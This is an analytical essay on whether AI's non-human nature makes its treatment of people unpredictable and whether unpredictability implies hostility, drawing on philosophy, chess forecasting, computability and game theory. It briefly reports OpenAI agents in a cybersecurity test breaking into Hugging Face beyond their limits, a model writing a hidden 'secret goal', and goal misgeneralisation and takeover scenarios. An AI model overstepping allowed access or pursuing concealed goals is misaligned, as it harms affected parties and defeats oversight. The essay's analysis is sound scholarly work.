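# Predicting how a non-human intelligence will treat people, and whether unpredictability is a reason to expect hostility

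## The argument that AI is unpredictable because it is not human

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad name for computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as holding a conversation, writing software or planning a journey. Many of these systems now act with little supervision, so it matters in practice how well people can predict what a mind unlike their own will do, and especially how it will treat them. This is an old question in the philosophy of mind, and decision theory, mathematics and AI research are also relevant to it. One common answer is that nobody can predict what AI will do because it is not human, and that this is why so many people expect it to turn against them.

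The philosopher Bert Olivier argues in *AI and the Sublime* (2026) that nobody can predict AI's conduct towards people "with any degree of certainty, or even probability", simply because AI is not human. Olivier calls it "radically other". Radical alterity, a term that recalls Emmanuel Levinas's ethics of "the Other", here means being so different from us that human experience is no guide to what the other will think or do. Olivier therefore finds it unsurprising that fiction takes an interest in hostile artificial beings, such as those that turn on their makers in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the *Terminator* films and the television series *Battlestar Galactica*.

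Most of the essay is about aesthetics. Immanuel Kant held that beautiful things suit the imagination, while sublime things overwhelm it, by their size or by a power that we watch from a safe place. Olivier applies this to three fictional AIs. Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's film *Her*, loves her user Theodore and hundreds of other people at the same time, and eventually leaves with other operating systems for a "place" that is nowhere on Earth. Eunice, in William Gibson's novel *Agency*, acts on the world through human intermediaries and means fairly well. Winston, in Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, impersonates powerful people and hires assassins. The essay ends by advising the millions who confide in AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to remember that these assistants are not human, or risk a rude reminder when something goes wrong.

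Olivier explains a fear here and does not try to prove that AI will be hostile. The three characters would not support such a proof anyway. Olivier presents all of them as inscrutable, yet one leaves, one helps and one kills. Invented cases cannot show how often real systems would do any of these things, but they show that an inscrutable being could do any of them.

### Two inferences

The popular version of the argument runs together two inferences, which need separate tests:

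(A) AI is not human, and therefore people cannot predict its conduct.

(B) People cannot predict AI's conduct, and therefore they should expect hostility.

Olivier asserts (A) outright. Something like (B) appears in the essay only to explain why storytellers imagine what they do, and explaining a fear does not justify it. A child who fears a dark room because she cannot see into it would fear it whether or not anything dangerous was inside.

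The argument that AI is unpredictable because it is not human is missing a step. Many things that are not human behave predictably. Astronomers date eclipses centuries ahead, for example, and a shepherd knows fairly well what the dog will do at the gate. The argument also has to assume that people can predict a mind only by comparing it with their own, and not from its past behavior or how it was built.

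How much (A) rules out also depends on the kind of prediction. Suppose an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human help, has to book a flight. Exact-action prediction means predicting which particular act the agent will perform, such as which web page it will open next. Outcome prediction means predicting the result, such as a ticket to Lisbon within the budget, but not the acts that lead to it. Statistical prediction means predicting how often a kind of behaviour will occur over many cases, such as how many of ten thousand bookings will exceed the budget.

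Nobody can predict an AI's conduct with certainty, but the same is true of a person's. The words "or even probability" rule out statistical prediction too, and taken literally, they cannot be right. Anyone who has used a chatbot for a week knows that it is far more likely to answer a question about cooking than to refuse it.

A defender of (A) could limit the claim to unfamiliar situations, where the case is stronger. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: if we know only that natural selection or training on data formed a mind, we can predict little about what it will want outside those conditions. This argument is related to (A) but better, and it depends on the change of circumstances rather than on the mind being non-human. It also applies to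 humans, since natural selection formed our minds.

The two inferences are also hard to hold together at full strength. If people cannot attach even a probability to what AI will do, they cannot attach a high one to its being hostile. Anyone who wants to keep (B) therefore needs either a rule for assigning probabilities in ignorance or some knowledge of the AI's goals. If they have that knowledge, the AI is no longer wholly unpredictable.

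### In what sense a language model is alien

At present the argument is mostly about language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make them. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data, much of it text from the internet. In pre-training, a neural network (many layers of simple connected units) repeatedly predicts what comes next in a document, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections after its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting human writing well requires some model of the people in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, the network has to keep track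 of what each of them wants and knows. The paper uses the word "persona" for a character that a model learns to simulate in this way. In post-training, developers adjust the network to act as an assistant by training it on chosen examples, rewarding good responses and penalising bad ones. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a web browser or a memory store, so that it can work as an agent.

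An AI's training is nothing like a human childhood, but the material is mostly human writing. Marks and his co-authors list three competing pictures of an AI assistant: a rigid program that matches patterns, an alien creature with inscrutable goals, and something like a digital human. (A) assumes the alien picture. But Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that "alien" has several meanings. They treat origin and abilities together, but separating the two is better for prediction and gives four senses.

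*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power, and the outcome sometimes surprises them. Pachocki argues that because this process differs so much from the one that produced human intelligence, nobody can assume that AI follows human principles by default, or extends them to new cases as a person would. This warning is sound, but it is a much weaker claim than (A), and much of the essay concerns ways of testing and monitoring what models do.

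A mind can also be unlike a human one in its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the word "jagged" for systems that do very well on hard tests and fail at some easy tasks. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems under competition-like conditions. At the time, a simple error could still derail an AI system partway through a long project. The Olympiad result would have been good evidence of a person's competence at simpler work, but it was not for these systems, so testers had to measure each ability separately.

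The stock example of an alien goal is a machine that cares only about making paperclips. Marks and his co-authors report that when they had Claude Opus 4 continue a thought that began with a warning to itself not to reveal its "secret goal", the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model drew on familiar stories about AI. So a bizarre goal can still be easy to state, and this one apparently came from human writing.

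Lastly, a mind can be alien in its concepts, like the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, whose behaviour scientists catalogue without ever understanding its thought. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that language models too may use distinctions for which no human has a concept, but they leave whether any do as an open empirical question.

A system can be alien in one of these senses without being alien in the others. A pocket calculator has an alien origin and alien abilities, yet people predict it perfectly. Strange goals mislead a forecaster who assumes ordinary ones, but much less once the forecaster learns what they are. Only alien concepts come close to radical alterity, and no one has yet shown that a language model has them. So when someone argues that AI is unpredictable because it is alien, it is fair to ask which sense they mean.

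### Harm with and without hostility

(B) needs the same care with the word "hostility", which in ordinary talk about AI covers almost any way in which a machine might hurt people. In the strict sense, hostility is wanting people harmed, as an end in itself or out of enmity. Indifference is giving people's welfare no weight, so that harm can come as a side effect of something else. Accidental harm needs neither: an agent that does give weight to people's welfare, or one that pursues no steady aim at all, can hurt them by mistake. (Whether a machine can want anything in the full sense is a separate question. "Wanting" here means only that its behaviour is organised around bringing something about.)

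Olivier's characters show how easily harm can be confused with hostility. Theodore suffers when he learns about Samantha's other loves, though Samantha wishes him no ill. In the novel, Winston arranges its creator's murder to win a larger audience for his scientific announcement. Even this is a doubtful case of hostility, because the killing serves a goal the victim himself had set and involves no enmity. Olivier also compares Winston and Eunice with psychopaths, who lack guilt and remorse, a comparison that fits indifference better than hatred.

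Many of the failures that the *International AI Safety Report* lists, such as invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice, look accidental. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked whether AI systems would fail by steadily pursuing goals that nobody intended or by taking senseless actions that serve no goal. Some incidents fall between the two. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki notes that they kept to a boundary against "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access) but overstepped other limits that their training in different settings should have taught them. This looks more like disregard than malice, and because it was selective, it is hard to describe as simply unpredictable.

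A hostile agent seeks out people to harm, while an indifferent one harms those who are in its way or who hold something it can use. With enough power, an indifferent agent could do as much damage as a hostile one. Better engineering reduces accidents but does not, by itself, fix the problem of a capable agent with the wrong aim. Defeating (B) would therefore show only that unpredictability is the wrong reason to expect hostility, not that AI is safe.

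### The argument in public debate

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide evidence in *Why They Disagree* that people do argue in these ways. They collected what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks into reasoning chains, each consisting of a conclusion and its premises, and a third model compared and merged the results. This produced 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human survival, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models then grouped chains that relied on the same causal story. The table shows five of these groups.

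| Line of reasoning | Starting point | End point | Chains (speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence | Very capable AI pursues goals that do not fit human welfare | Extinction or catastrophe | 14 (12) |
| No evolved drives | AI did not evolve, so it has no urge to dominate | AI has no motive to threaten people | 6 (5) |
| Alien minds | AI need not resemble a human mind | People cannot predict it, and it dominates or harms them | 5 (4) |
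| Hostile uprising | AI becomes autonomous or escapes control | AI turns on its makers | 4 (4) |
| Protective indifference or curiosity | AI loses interest in people, or finds life fascinating | AI leaves people alone or preserves them | 3 (3) |

Alien minds and hostile uprising are separate entries. Speakers in the first group argue from (A) to domination or harm without claiming that the AI becomes an enemy. Those in the second predict an enemy, as in *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, but they argue from autonomy or escape. The full argument from "not human" through "unpredictable" to "hostile" therefore combines two lines of thought that these speakers mostly kept apart. The "no evolved drives" group is an even bigger problem for the argument, because it starts from much the same premise as Olivier, that AI is not a creature like us, and concludes that AI has no reason to attack.

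Two other speakers, on the optimistic side, traced the fear to a century of stories about robot takeovers. In their account, the stories produce the expectation of hostility, whereas Olivier thinks unpredictability produces the stories, and both could be true.

The numbers are small, and the guests of one podcast do not represent the public. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled chains without reservation, but they checked only how the chains were extracted, not how they were grouped. Koçak and colleagues also do not judge whether any of the arguments is sound. When they compared opposed chains about human survival, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned causes (40.1%) or forecasts (25.7%), and only 11.1% concerned values. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge the arguments, because evidence can bear on disputes about causes and forecasts.

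Inference (A) comes first because its conclusion is the starting point for (B). Testing (A) means deciding whether to forecast an act, an outcome or a rate, and then finding out which limits on prediction also apply to humans, so that they are not treated as specific to AI. The next topic is the evidence about a non-human mind, which includes the beliefs and goals an observer can attribute to it, its past behaviour, and the way its makers built it. (B) then raises the question of what probability of hostility, if any, follows from ignorance alone. A separate question is what harm to expect from an agent whose goals are partly known. The last question is how to act towards a mind while some uncertainty remains.

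## Deciding what to predict: exact actions or results

Chess shows how much depends on what a forecast is about, because chess players have a rating system that turns a difference in skill into a number. In the Elo system, if one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5 each. At a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At a gap of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. One of the best players in the world, rated 2,800, should score about 99 points in 100 games against a strong club player rated 2,000.

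The club player cannot predict the champion's moves nearly as well. Even if she had a 50% chance of guessing each one, her chance of guessing forty in a row would be (1/2)^40, about one in a trillion. Yet she can be almost sure that she will lose. Part of the reason is that the champion wins in an enormous number of possible games. But the club player also wins in an enormous number of possible games, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

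The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a thought experiment in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). An amateur assigns probabilities to Garry Kasparov's possible next moves in any given chess position. A computer then plays by picking its moves at random with those probabilities. The amateur's forecast in any given position is therefore the same for both opponents, yet the amateur expects to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move the amateur thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder, but if Kasparov makes one, he has probably seen something the amateur missed.

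A person can have the same beliefs about two chess opponents' next moves but opposite beliefs about the result. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would assign probabilities to entire games and could calculate the probability of each result from them. People cannot do that calculation, so knowing that Kasparov chooses moves in order to win gives them information about the result that their guesses about single moves leave out.

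Anything that corrects its course towards a target will ordinarily reach a predictable result by unpredictable steps, even if it is no genius or has no mind at all. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. One reader of that essay gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Its owner can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in.

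### From Vinge's wall to Vingean uncertainty

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had earlier drawn a much gloomier conclusion from the idea of a superior mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. After that point, which he called the Singularity, people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He had once wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, but when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

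The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) that Vinge's idea combined separate claims about very rapid change, superhuman intelligence and unpredictability, and that the last could be false even if the others were true. The unpredictability claim is also very strong, since it means that people not only lack knowledge of the later world but cannot get it. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the change go well, because nobody could tell what any present choice would lead to, though this does not show that the claim is false.

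Bostrom then listed things he thought people could foresee. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Above all, a very powerful agent would shape the world to fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could roughly predict what the world would become. Forecasters could list the values that the most influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared, and treat each as a possible end state. Even then, it might be hard to work out which physical arrangement best satisfies a given value, and people might have no idea what living in that world would feel like.

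The weak point is inferring the machine's values from its makers' values. In 1998, Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. That was before anyone had to get a goal into a large neural network by training it, and the possibility of such a mistake now needs far more attention than he gave it.

In his reply in the same collection, Robin Hanson challenged the claim that people would understand post-humans as little as goldfish understand people, a comparison that made Vinge's wall seem plausible. He argued that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, while a mind that can think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general may grasp the general nature of a more capable one. He expected the view ahead to fade gradually, as it always does, with no sharp horizon. In another exchange that year,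 someone wrote that a post-human whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that a "vast region of predictability" lies between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

The programmer Hal Finney used even simpler animals, insects, as his example in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Insects know nothing of human society, but butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would have tried to catch them. Lice and cockroaches live successfully alongside humans. Insects' expectations are crude, but they cover what matters to them, which is how a far more capable creature will treat them. The example is good, with the large reservation that natural selection fitted insects to their surroundings over countless generations, while people would be meeting a superior mind for the first time.

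In that discussion, Vinge made a milder claim than he had in his essay. He put the point as a matter of degree, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He also said he enjoyed speculating about what would follow, and he ranked several scenarios by likelihood.

The later idea of Vingean uncertainty keeps the part of his worry that was right. According to the entry *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site about advanced AI, people facing a sufficiently intelligent agent become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The entry explicitly rejects the view that they can know nothing about it. It makes an exception for simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn perfect play, so a superintelligence has no brilliant move that would surprise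 them.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn the difficulty with exact actions into a theorem. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof is short enough to set out in full:

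1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Whoever can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in line 1 is false.

Line 1 has to mean that the person can predict all the decisions, because predicting a few of them would not make anyone as smart as the system. For example, when Kasparov is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty. Yudkowsky, who calls himself a very weak player, could also rule out some of Kasparov's moves, such as one that allows checkmate on the next turn. The proof can therefore establish at most that nobody can predict every decision, which is compatible with predicting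 nearly all of them. The full title of the journal version correctly limits the claim to the impossibility of accurately predicting "all actions" of a smarter agent.

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Outside board games, being able to predict an action doesn't always make someone able to carry it out. A passenger may correctly predict that the pilot will choose the left-hand runway, but she still cannot land the plane.

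The main problem is in line 3, because someone can match a decision without matching the intellect behind it. The simplest way is to run a copy. If the program contains no element of chance, someone with a second Deep Blue could give it the same position and the same computing time, then read off the move without knowing how a bishop moves. Arbital's version of the principle excludes this case by covering only prediction without machine aid. One reader suggested that a person could even work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper, but conceded that it would take impossibly long.

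A defender can reply that the copy is doing the predicting, and that it is as good at chess as the original. This is fair, and the principle still holds as a claim about unaided human thought. But forecasters do not have to work unaided. In a 1997 mailing-list post, Bostrom remarked that a horizon of the kind Vinge described is relative to the observer, and disappears for anyone who finds a way to make a meaningful prediction. Copying does have limits. The copy needs the same inputs as the original, which is easy to arrange on a chessboard but hard in a busy office. Most AI assistants also choose their words partly at random, so several copies may give different answers. In that case the copies yield a statistical prediction rather than an exact one.

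Knowing the goal can also be enough to predict an exact action, if the situation leaves only one sensible way to pursue that goal. The passenger on the way to the airport could not have predicted most of the turns. But if a sign at the last junction points right to the airport, and no other road leads there, she can predict that turn without being good at navigation, because she knows where the driver wants to go.

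*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* makes a more careful attempt to repair line 3. It starts from the premise that a more intelligent agent has a better internal model of its environment. To predict that agent's behaviour, a less intelligent one would have to reproduce the better model inside its own worse one, which looks like a contradiction. The essay accepts that the weaker agent might conceivably get by with a simpler or faster method, but calls this implausible in practice, partly because artificial neural networks are already much faster than people. That is a reasonable answer, though weaker than a proof. The argument also treats a model as better or worse as a whole, but a tenant may know much less about the world than her landlord and still know exactly what he will do if the rent is late.

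Line 4 assumes that minds can be ranked in a single order from least to most intelligent. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) themselves mark this proof as not rigorous in a table of such theorems, and put a question mark beside the definition of "superhuman". Present systems do not fit a single ranking because they are strong at some tasks and weak at others, so the argument has to be made separately for each kind of work. Line 4 also compares the machine with one person at a time, but groups already understand things that no single member does, as Hanson observed in his reply to Vinge.

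A fairly modest version of Yampolskiy's claim is sensible. When a system outperforms people in a complicated field, nobody will foresee all of its actions by thought alone. In his own examples, the makers of Deep Blue, of the quiz-playing program Watson and of AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, did not know what their system would do at each turn, but they knew that it would try to win.

Yampolskiy also accepts that unpredictability in this sense does not make better-than-random statistical prediction impossible. It limits how accurate such prediction can be, especially for very advanced systems in unfamiliar fields. He agrees that people can usually predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing the intermediate steps, and concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but can still be made safer, because its designers can make some predictions about it. If he is right,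 nobody can guarantee that AI is safe, but this does not support Olivier's stronger claim that nobody can attach even a probability to what AI will do.

### What this does to the first inference

Inference (A) was that people cannot predict AI's conduct because AI is not human. Yampolskiy's proof is probably the most direct argument that they cannot predict it, but it relies on the system being smarter than the predictor, not on its being non-human. The same reasoning applies equally well to an amateur trying to predict Kasparov's chess moves.

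Vinge's essay supports the same conclusion. It lists four routes to superhuman intelligence, two of which start with human beings: closer links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The character Vinge could not write about was an amplified human. If greater intelligence does create a barrier to prediction, the barrier would apply to a sufficiently enhanced person but not to a non-human system less capable than people.

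An AI does not have to be more intelligent than people to surprise them. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital passage noting that an AI less competent than a person overall could still baffle people if it searched for solutions where they have trouble looking. In this case, the unfamiliar way of thinking itself makes the AI harder to predict, which offers the best chance of defending (A). Even so, people can study the AI's search method, and the difficulty is again in predicting its actions. Theorems about computation set a separate limit on prediction, which does not depend on whether the AI or the person is more intelligent.

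The reason an AI system is unpredictable affects what we should expect from it. A defender of (A) might object that the reason hardly matters, because AI systems will be unpredictable anyway if they outperform people at nearly everything. That may well be true of their exact actions. But in Vingean uncertainty, an agent's ability makes the results of its actions easier to predict. We would have no such help in predicting results if an agent were unpredictable only because it was foreign to us.

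### Knowing the goal

Predicting a result without predicting the actions that lead to it requires knowing something about the agent's goals and abilities. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says that a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend must know that the friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. If she is wrong about all this, she will be wrong about the destination, however confident she feels. This requirement is easy to overlook in chess because the rules define winning, everyone knows them, and a professional is almost always trying to win.

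Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem, argue that the chess example stops being reassuring at this point. They accept that a user of AlphaGo, another program that plays Go, does not need to predict its next move so long as the move brings it closer to winning. But someone has to establish what an AI system is trying to achieve. Suppose that engineers train a robot to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to prefer red floors. Both goals produce the same behavior inside the maze, so a good training score does not show which one the robot learned. Outside the maze, a robot that prefers red floors would start painting the ground if it had a pot of red paint.

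Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a "goal" is only a summary of what a system tends to do, then using the goal to predict its behaviour is circular. This seems too strong. We can't observe Kasparov's goals directly either, but his record of wins is still good evidence that he will play to win the next game. Inferring a goal from past results and using it to predict future ones is ordinary induction, which can fail if circumstances change. It is circular only if the forecaster needs to know the future behaviour before naming the goal.

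Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests that forecasters can sometimes infer an agent's goals from its designers' intentions, if the designers are competent, or from a particular person's goals, if the agent is a copy of that person's brain. Even without knowing the final goal, they may be able to predict some of the means, because agents with different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones (instrumental convergence).

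Knowing an agent's goal doesn't tell us how the agent will pursue it, which matters a great deal to bystanders. A passenger can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether the driver will run a red light on the way. Yampolskiy similarly argues that there are endless paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Even if a travel agent program reliably finds a ticket to Lisbon within the budget, we may not know whether it will use somebody else's discount code.

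So a forecast about how an AI will treat people should name the result that concerns them, not just the task. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether the outcome a system brings about will fall within a chosen set, which may be as broad as "humanity survives" or as narrow as "the system does not lie to its operators". For the travel program, the set could be all the bookings in which nobody else pays. Predicting that a booking will fall in that set is much easier than predicting every click, but it requires some idea of what the program will and will not do to get a cheap ticket.

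## Limits on prediction that hold for human beings too

Mathematics, philosophy and economics all contain arguments that it can be impossible to predict a particular result, such as whether a travel program will ever charge a stranger's account. A defender of (A) may want to use these arguments, so it matters whether any of them depends on the agent being non-human.

### No general method for judging programs

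In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single method can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has a particular feature of behaviour. Rice's theorem applies to any feature of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not to features of how the code is written.

The theorem grew out of Alan Turing's earlier proof that no mechanical method can always tell whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. The method would be wrong about that program.

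Suppose someone had a perfect detector of programs that charge strangers' accounts. To find out whether some other program stops, she could write a new one that runs it in isolation and then charges a stranger's account. The new program makes the charge only if the old one stops, so she could use the detector to answer Turing's question for every program, which is impossible.

The theorem does not settle what people can learn about a particular program. A program that only prints "hello" will never charge anybody, and neither will a travel program with no connection to a payment system, however complicated the rest of its code is. Engineers can also use a checker that rejects every dangerous program along with some harmless ones, and write their own programs so that the checker accepts them.

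Language models are hard to check for the more ordinary reason that there are far too many texts to try. Anyone with access to a model can run it on one text and see how it responds, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10^5,000 different texts that are 1,000 pieces long.

Rice's theorem also applies to programs that people carry out by hand. A clerk with unlimited time and paper could run any program this way, and no general method could determine whether the clerk would ever write down a given word. If the brain works like a computer, the theorem should cover the rest of human behaviour too. Someone who rejects that view can't apply the theorem to the brain, but that is no reason to think people are easier to predict.

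### An agent who defies the forecast

The program that does the opposite of what the method predicts has a human counterpart. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an agent who has to choose between several options and badly wants to prove a predictor wrong. If u is the value to him of surprising the predictor, and v stands for the value of each option when the predictor has foreseen it, the condition is

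u > max(v) − min(v).

The person being predicted would rather surprise the predictor with his worst option than take his best one as expected. He also knows everything the predictor knows about him and has time to work out what follows from it.

Suppose a person wants to defy any forecast of his choice and has the same information as the predictor. If that information implies that he will choose the third option, he works that out and picks another, so the information implies something false. The only alternative is that it implies no definite choice. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help the predictor, because the person can reconstruct it.

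Scriven limited the result to precise forecasts. If there are a hundred options, a predictor can still be fairly confident that the agent will avoid any particular one, and in general, the less informative a forecast is, the more likely it is to be right. He also applied the argument to computers, since a programmer could easily program one to try to defy its predictor.

Scriven's proof of human unpredictability tacitly assumes that at some point the predictor and the agent both have enough time to finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, saw no reason to believe this. The predictor and the agent are each modelling the other, so the calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. If the agent has an hour to think, the predictor may need two hours to foresee the outcome, but then the agent may need three to reconstruct the forecast.

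Without that assumption, one of them always runs out of time. If the agent does, he never learns the forecast and can't deliberately defy it. If the predictor does, she fails only because she needed more time. For any given predictor there could be an agent who escapes, but Scriven wanted an agent whom no possible predictor could foresee, and for any given agent there could be a predictor with enough capacity. Scriven could try to rescue the proof by giving the agent unlimited capacity, but the predictor could then have it too. Unless the hidden assumption is true, the two would then go on calculating for ever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

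The objection defeats Scriven's general claim, but a fast machine could still be hard to forecast, because success then depends on which side can calculate more. To defeat a prediction, a machine that out-calculates its forecasters would also need to know what they know and have a motive to prove them wrong, which many teenagers have but a program that books flights does not.

### Rational opponents

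Few agents want to be unpredictable for its own sake, but ordinary competition can make them hard to predict. Dean Foster and Peyton Young demonstrate this with a children's game in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). Two players each put down a penny, heads or tails up. If the pennies match, Beth gives Adam a prize, and if they differ, Adam gives Beth one. When the prize is always a dollar, the solution is for both players to make heads and tails equally likely. Neither can then predict the other's next choice, though each knows the odds are even.

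Foster and Young then change the prizes. Two heads win Adam an ice cream and two tails win him a milkshake, while Beth wins a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which way the pennies differ. The players meet every day, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose Adam notices that Beth has been alternating and expects her to play tails tomorrow. He wants a match, so he will play tails. But if Beth has learned to predict Adam, she foresees this and plays heads, so his prediction is wrong. The players can't both predict correctly if each is certain to play a particular side.

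For both to predict well, at least one of them has to be choosing at random, with the other knowing the odds. A rational player will choose at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If Beth thinks that Adam will play heads with probability 0.127, her tastes have to satisfy

0.127 × (buying an ice cream) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a milkshake),

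where each bracket stands for the value she puts on that outcome. Her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that the two sides are exactly equal is zero. On any given day, therefore, at least one player is predicting badly.

This reasoning covers players who think only about the current prize. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead. If the uncertainty about tastes is small and the players learn only from the moves they see, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other.

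A bystander can sometimes predict the statistics of a game even when the players keep failing to predict each other. If each player assumes that the other will keep choosing heads and tails as often as before, and makes the best reply, the overall proportions of each settle down in the long run.

The players in this theorem have tastes, beliefs and varying degrees of patience, and they could be human or non-human. Adam and Beth's conflict makes them hard to predict, because each gains by outguessing the other. (B) is an inference in the opposite direction, from unpredictability to conflict. But unpredictability can also arise without conflict, as it does with the weather.

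### Systems without a shortcut

Some systems are hard to forecast even though they aren't competing with anybody. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working out its position on every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many systems allow no such shortcut, a property he called computational irreducibility. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps takes about as much computation as the system itself performs in those steps.

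His favourite examples were cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row holds 0 or 1, and at every step it takes a new value that depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Some produce rows that look random.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a blurred view of a cellular automaton's row of cells might be predictable even when the full row isn't. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single value, and looked for a rule that the blocks obey. Running the original automaton and then blurring the result had to give exactly the same row as blurring the starting row and then running the new rule. For 240 of the 256 elementary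 cellular automata, they found a rule that passed this test.

Rule 146, for instance, produces a seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which any solid stretch of 1s shrinks from both ends until it disappears. This happens because under rule 146 three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier. An observer can therefore predict how long each solid stretch will last without being able to predict any particular cell.

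The rule 146 result offers only limited reassurance, because nobody had proved that the rule is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, and their forecast for it contains almost no information. The pattern 01010 may appear in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it, so an observer can predict that it will be absent from every later row. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that larger blocks are more likely to obey some rule of their own. Even so, the predictable feature may be one that nobody cares about. Whether an agent will harm somebody is also a coarse question, but no theorem guarantees that the answer is among the predictable features of a brain or a neural network.

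### How well people can predict people

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well human lives can be predicted, using a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The 160 teams received almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. They then had to predict these outcomes for other families.

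The organisers scored the forecasts by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the best forecasts were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 1 and someone who guesses the average every time scores 0, the best score for school grades was 0.19. The size of the error depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the forecasting team's technique.

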